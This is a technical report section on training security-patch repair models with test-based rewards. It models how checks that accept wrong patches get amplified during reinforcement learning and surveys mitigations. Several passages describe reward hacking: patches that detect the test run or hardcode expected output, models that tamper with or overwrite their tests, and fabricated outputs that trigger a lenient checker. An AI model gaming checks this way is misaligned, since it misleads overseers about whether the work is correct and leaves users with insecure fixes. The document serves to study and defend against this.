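### The supply of runnable tasks

Collections of vulnerabilities that a script can build, attack and test have grown quickly since 2025. The table lists some of the main collections and omits the build check, which they all need.

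| Collection | Tasks | What it can run against a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Vul4C | 144 | Exploit; tests for 68 tasks |
| SEC-bench | 300 | PoV |
| AutoPatchBench | 136 | PoV, fuzzing, comparison with the developers' fix |
| PATCHEVAL | 230 | Security and functionality tests |
| PVBench | 209 | PoV, regression tests, maintainers' fix tests |
| Le, Shi and Xing's bugs | 112 | PoV, regression tests, maintainers' fix tests |
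| PatchBench | 213 | Several PoVs, output comparison, unit tests |
| CWE-bench | 250 | Exploits and functionality tests |

Together, the collections contain about 1,600 tasks but probably fewer distinct flaws, because several draw on OSS-Fuzz. Repair-R1 alone had more than three times as many bugs for training. The collections are also benchmarks, so a model trained on them could no longer be fairly evaluated on them.

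PoVs are much easier to find than complete tasks, thanks to OSS-Fuzz, and a reward for writing exploits, like the one for MiMo-V2.6, needs no regression tests. Other published research also favours tasks with a reward that is easy to obtain. *Reinforcement Learning for Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Caro Vásquez, Figueroa Flores and Marquez Ortega, 2026) reviews 21 studies published up to July 2026, 15 on fuzzing and three on detecting vulnerabilities directly. It attributes the imbalance partly to the fact that a fuzzer gets a reward whenever it reaches new code, while detection depends on labelled examples. The review excludes studies that deal only with repair, so it can't show how many repair systems have trained on execution.

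Little is public about training on the complete basic check for security patches, and none of the vulnerability repair systems above used it. The closest published rule is in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, which covers only contest programs. Because no training runs using the check on security patches have been published, no held-out results show whether it would produce a better repair model than similarity or a learned verifier. It is unknown whether AI laboratories have trained on it without publishing.

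Even a small collection of runnable tasks could help trainers who use other rewards. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends comparing how an easily computed score ranks answers with how a more reliable check ranks them, and watching during training for the reward to rise while accuracy does not. Vul4C's 144 flaws are too few to train a large model, but they are enough for trainers to replay exploits against a sample of patches and see whether those with high similarity scores stop the attack.

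## What training does with a check that accepts wrong patches

No published training run has used the basic check as a reward, so predictions about its effects rest on calculation, experiments with simpler tasks, and audits of the data used to train coding models. This evidence suggests that a check can work tolerably as a filter and still make a poor reward.

When a developer uses the check to filter patches, the model that writes them doesn't change. If a tenth of its attempts are wrong patches that pass, that share stays the same however many patches the developer checks, and a reviewer can still catch some of them later. When a trainer uses the same check as a reward, each wrong patch that passes makes the model more likely to write similar ones in the next batch. Random mistakes in the check tend to cancel out over many updates, but mistakes that always favour the same kind of patch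 add up.

### A model with three outcomes

Suppose that at the start of training, 20% of a model's attempts at one flaw are correct, 10% are wrong but plausible, and 70% fail the check. A correct patch earns 0.95 on average, because the check wrongly rejects one in twenty, for example when a test is unreliable. A wrong but plausible patch always passes and earns 1, and a failure earns 0. The check accepts 29% of the attempts, and about a third of those are wrong, which is a little less than the 42.3% in PVBench.

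Let $c$, $w$ and $f$ be the shares of correct, wrong and failed patches, and let $\bar r = 0.95c+w$ be the average reward. In an idealised update, each share grows in proportion to its own reward minus the average:

$$\dot c = c\,(0.95-\bar r),\qquad \dot w = w\,(1-\bar r),\qquad \dot f = -f\,\bar r.$$

At the start $\bar r$ is 0.29, so the correct share grows at a rate of 0.66 and the wrong share at 0.71. Both gain at the expense of the failures, at almost the same speed. Subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the average and leaves the change in the odds of correct against wrong:

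$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{c}{w} = 0.95-1 = -0.05.$$

The odds start at 2 to 1 and slowly get worse. Solving the equations gives the three shares at any time $t$, where $t$ measures the amount of training:

$$c:w:f \;=\; 0.2\,e^{0.95t} \,:\, 0.1\,e^{t} \,:\, 0.7.$$

Failures fall to 1% when the first two terms add up to 99 times 0.7, or 69.3. This happens at $t\approx 5.62$, where the terms are 41.7 and 27.6. About 60% of the patches are then correct and 39% are wrong but pass the check, so the pass rate is $0.95\cdot 0.60+0.39$, or 96%.

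The trainer sees the pass rate climb from 29% to 96%, but wrong patches have grown from a tenth to almost two fifths of the model's output. Further training raises the pass rate but lowers the share of correct patches, and by $t\approx 14$ the pass rate is 97.5% and half of the patches are wrong. Stopping earlier doesn't help much, since the correct share never exceeds 60%. On a harder flaw, where the model starts with 10% correct and 20% wrong patches, 72% of its patches are wrong by the time failures reach 1%.

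This simplified calculation treats one flaw in isolation, whereas a real model that learns to add a guard for one flaw will probably do so for others. It groups all wrong patches together, and it ignores chance by assuming unlimited samples. New kinds of patch can't appear either, because a kind that starts with a share of zero stays at zero.

The update rule is a simplification too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training on unreliable rewards as a form of natural selection. They show that the rule above is the small-step limit of an update that charges the model for moving away from its previous version. GRPO without that charge gives an extra advantage to whatever is already common. Applied to the three outcomes, with shares $s_i$ and rewards $r_i$, their equation becomes, apart from a common factor that only changes the speed,

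$$\dot s_i = s_i\Bigl[s_i(r_i-\bar r)-\sum_j s_j^2(r_j-\bar r)\Bigr].$$

This version gives an extra advantage to whichever kind of patch is more common at the start. In the first example, correct patches start out twice as common as wrong ones, so the advantage goes to them. Solved numerically, the example has about 84% correct and 15% wrong patches when failures fall to 1%, after which wrong patches slowly become more common.

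### Why consistent errors do more harm

A stricter check changes the result considerably, even if it catches only half of the wrong patches. If it rejects each wrong patch at random half the time, a wrong patch gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and the odds move towards correct patches at a rate of 0.45. Another check might always catch the same half, for example by rejecting every patch like B and accepting every patch like C. The table compares the shares when failures have fallen to 1%.

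| How the check treats wrong patches | Correct | Wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 60% | 39% | 96% |
| Always accepts half of the kinds and never the others | 74% | 25% | 95% |
| Accepts any of them half the time, at random | 96% | 3% | 93% |

The checks in the last two rows have the same error rate before training. The consistent check always passes certain kinds of wrong patch, so these still earn a reward of 1 and training selects them. With the random check, no wrong patch does better than a correct patch for long. The pass rate is misleading here, because it is lowest for the check that produces the best model.

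Rad and colleagues studied checks that make random errors. In their theory, the outcome depends on $J$, the rate at which a check accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. If $J$ is positive, errors slow the learning without changing where it ends, so a check with $J=0.5$ takes roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, the model gets worse. In their experiments on Python programming tasks with Qwen-2.5-3B, the model switched from improving to getting worse at $J=0$, as predicted.

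In the three-outcome example, $J$ starts at 0.825 because the check accepts 95% of correct patches and 12.5% of incorrect ones. As failures disappear during training, almost all the remaining incorrect patches are ones that pass the check, and $J$ falls to about −0.025 by the time failures reach 1%. A trainer who measured the check only before training would have expected it to work.

Published experiments fit this distinction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study they describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 5% to 72% on a set of maths problems even with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without any flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, so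 how well a model tolerates random errors depends on the model. False acceptances also do more harm than false rejections at the same value of $J$.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and OLMo models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact check is easy to write, and planted random or consistent errors in the check. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the check consistently accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and the models stopped improving.

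One version of the check accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and the model learned to open with that word and still do the sum properly. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% when trained with the exact check. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

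To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how common each trigger was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Common triggers that tended to appear in wrong answers caused a collapse, while those that tended to appear in right answers only stalled learning. Rare triggers that tended to appear in wrong answers mostly disappeared, because the check still rewarded the many correct answers without them.

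Security patches probably contain both kinds of common trigger. Correct patches often include a null check at the crash site, so rewarding that check too generously might only stall the model. Deleting a feature is usually incompatible with a correct repair, so it is more like the "python" trigger.

Training with a check that accepts fewer wrong answers doesn't guarantee a better model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly correct answers that the check accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true value, and the models did worse. They seem to have learned from the one-sided reward to overestimate or underestimate.

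False rejections did less damage. One check rejected every answer in English, and at the start almost every correct answer was in English. After a delay, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy rose. A reward that always rejects one style of correct patch might similarly push a model towards another style, if the model already writes some patches in that style. If the check rejects every correct patch for a flaw, the model can't learn anything useful from it.

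### An experiment with real test suites

Planted errors may be easier to exploit than the errors in ordinary tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python exercises. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, which accept many wrong programs, and the other used about a hundred generated tests per exercise instead. Both sets had the same exercises, random seeds and number of training steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

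The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On held-out exercises, the model trained on the weak tests did only 0.20 points worse than the model trained on the stronger tests, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs didn't grow over the 400 steps. Two other small models gave similar results.

This is the best evidence that weak tests can be fairly harmless. Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and that training selected from these kinds but produced no new ones. That agrees with the three-outcome model, in which the ratio of correct to wrong passing patches barely changes at first. In the most persistent case, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different from each other, so the model had no single trick to learn.

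Patches to large C programs may behave differently. An early return or a guard at the crash site is a trick that works on many flaws, so a model could reuse it across tasks. A larger model in a longer run would also have more chances to find such tricks, and Zhang limits the claims to models of this size and runs of 400 steps. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on checks for agents that work in whole repositories, and of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

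### An audit of code training data

Some of the data that coding agents train on already contains wrong patches that passed their tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) audits such data, but covers ordinary bugs in Python projects rather than vulnerabilities.

Rajan first tested how easily a wrong patch could pass. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and was asked to write patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches in each project's own environment and compared the passing ones with the official fix, first by their text and then by their behaviour on 6 to 12 inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, passing patches behaved differently from the official fix on 22.4% of the tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5,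 the figure was 57.8%, or 32% when the model didn't see the official fix.

One of these patches checked which functions were running and changed its behaviour only inside the two tests. Another returned the exact text that a test expected, whatever the input.

The comparison with the official fix was necessary. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the only passing patches were the official fix or equivalent to it. An attacker that had not seen the official fix also reproduced it in 31% of its passing "wrong" patches.

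Rajan then examined real training data. SWE-smith is a collection of Python tasks in which researchers inserted bugs into working projects. Its builders released 5,016 recorded repair attempts that they had used to train a coding agent, each included because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the official fix and found that 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the bug report described.

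That figure is an upper limit on the share of wrong fixes, because a difference can be harmless. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. Two further model reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the verdicts, and the 12 projects were not a random sample.

Some of the wrong fixes would weaken security. One removed a login service's requirement for an encrypted connection and its check on how requests are signed. In a second public data set, R2E-Gym, the model classified 5.4% of the sampled patches as wrong, including one that shared a cookie with every subdomain despite a setting meant to prevent that.

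SWE-smith used the tests as a filter and trained its agent to imitate the patches that passed. In the three-outcome example, one round of this gives 66% correct and 34% wrong patches, about the same as reinforcement learning gives. The wrong examples may also affect later training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real success rate collapsed. Most of the wrong fixes in SWE-smith look like honest mistakes, so the comparison is loose.

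### Repairing the tests

New tests written to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write a test for each wrong patch in 11 tasks, then ran the tests on the official fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. One required a function to decode special characters when it should encode them, and another imported a module under the wrong name. If a trainer added such a test to the reward, the correct patch would earn 0 and only a wrong one could earn a reward.

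Running each test on the official fix catches this mistake, but a test that passes there can still accept the wrong patch. Rajan asked a language model whether each test would block the wrong patch it targeted, then ran the tests to check the answers. Of the 61 "yes" answers that could be checked this way, only 31 were right. In the simplest version of the procedure, the model judged seven of eight weak tasks repaired, but the test runs confirmed only one.

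A stricter procedure works much better. It runs each test and keeps it only if the official fix passes and the wrong patch fails. Rajan used it to produce tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. The procedure needs an official fix and a known wrong patch, so it suits old vulnerabilities and not new ones.

Checks can still accept wrong patches after a large repair effort. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, with one attempt in each of two settings, and got a wrong patch accepted on 23 of them.

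### Checks that the model cannot see

Hiding the PoV and the tests prevents a model from writing code that recognises them, such as a condition on a length of exactly 300. It doesn't prevent the model from adding a guard or an early return that passes tests it has never seen. To reject those patches, the hidden check has to be stricter than the visible one.

A strict check is usually too slow to run on every patch, but a trainer can run it on a random sample. Suppose it rejects every wrong patch and no correct ones, and is run on a fraction $\varphi$ of the patches that pass the basic check. The average reward for a wrong patch is then $1-\varphi$, which is less than the 0.95 for a correct patch when $\varphi$ exceeds 5%. With $\varphi$ at 10%, 72% of patches are correct and 27% are wrong when failures reach 1%. With $\varphi$ at 50%, 96% are correct and 3% are wrong. If the strict check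 takes 20 times as much compute as the basic one, running it on a tenth of all patches triples the total compute for checking.

Egashira and colleagues similarly used the exact check on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. One exact step in ten was mostly enough where the model had stalled, but one in two was needed where it had collapsed. The model usually kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

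A trainer can also keep a strict check out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting such a score beside the training reward. In the three-outcome example, the strict score would be 60% and the pass rate 96%. Monitoring reveals the problem but doesn't fix it, and if the trainer keeps adjusting the run until the hidden score improves, the run gradually becomes optimized for that score too.

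### Penalties for wrong patches

A trainer can subtract points for a wrong patch instead of only withholding the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* notes that CodeRL, a 2022 system for writing programs, used graded penalties. A penalty for wrong patches has to depend on a stricter check, because the basic one cannot tell a wrong patch from a correct one.

If the strict check detects a wrong patch with probability $d$ and the penalty is $\lambda$, the patch earns on average

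$$(1-d)-\lambda d = 1-d\,(1+\lambda).$$

If an accepted patch earns a reward of 1, a 10% detection rate with a penalty of 4 gives wrong patches an average reward of 0.5, the same as detecting half of them without a penalty. A large penalty can make up for rare checking, and raising the penalty takes no extra compute.

The risk is false alarms. Sarker and Lahiri's language-model judge flagged 79% of wrong patches and 19% of correct ones. With a penalty of 1, a correct patch would earn about 0.59 on average. But if the judge always misses one kind of wrong patch, that kind still earns 1, and its advantage over a correct patch grows from 0.05 to 0.41. With a penalty of 4, a correct patch would earn about 0.05, hardly more than a patch that does nothing, and the model being trained might learn not to attempt hard flaws. The effect is smaller if the judge consistently flags certain correct patches,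 because the model being trained can switch to others.

Penalties can also be too mild. Under the accuracy multiplier in the AI Cyber Challenge, a guess was worthwhile even with a 2% chance of being right.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could overwrite its own tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations that accompanied cheating, and reduced the credit for attempts that scored high on it. The cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the model solved only 12% of the problems. The method requires access to the model's internals and worked against one kind of cheating. It may not detect an ordinary incomplete fix, which the model might write in the same way as a correct one.

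Another approach adjusts the training update for the check's known error rates. This works when errors are random, but Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

### Discarding tasks with weak tests

Zhang tested whether a trainer could find the weak exercises before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and Zhang measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. This measure predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 exercises that the audit marked as weak, 46% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2% on the other 173.

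The same audit for vulnerabilities would involve writing 16 patches per flaw and testing the passing ones with a long fuzzing run or the maintainers' fix tests. Auditing 1,600 flaws once would take at most 25,600 strict checks, far fewer than a training run would need if it checked every patch this strictly.

Discarding the weak tasks loses data, though. Zhang's audit marked 31% of the exercises, and runnable vulnerabilities are much scarcer than Python exercises. The discarded flaws would also tend to be the hard ones, such as the 59 in PVBench for which every passing patch was wrong, so the model would train mainly on flaws it can already repair. Fixing only the worst tests loses less data. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the 18 worst sets of tests in Zhang's experiment would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

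The audit is also least reliable on hard tasks, where few samples pass. In each of Zhang's three model families, one exercise had no false acceptances in the audit, yet more than half of its rewards in training went to wrong programs. The audit included at most four passing samples for each of these exercises.

### Reviewing a sample by hand

Expert review is too slow to serve as a reward, but it can show what the model is learning from the reward. At 16 minutes per patch, reviewing 100 patches takes about 27 hours and measures the share of wrong patches to within about 10 percentage points. Getting within 5 points takes roughly 370 patches and 98 hours. Reviewing 100 patches at each of ten stages of a training run would take about 270 hours.

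A sample of 100 patches will usually include a trick that has become common. The sample has a 5% chance of missing a trick that appears in 3% of the model's patches, and a 37% chance of missing one that appears in 1%. Reviewers may therefore notice a new trick only after training has begun to amplify it.

Reviewers also need to separate bad patches from bad tests. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs that the weak tests had rewarded and the stronger tests had rejected. Under the first set of written rules, 69% counted as wrong, but this fell to 48% after further rounds of review identified more faulty tests and invalid inputs. A trainer who penalised every program that failed the stronger tests would therefore have penalised many acceptable ones.
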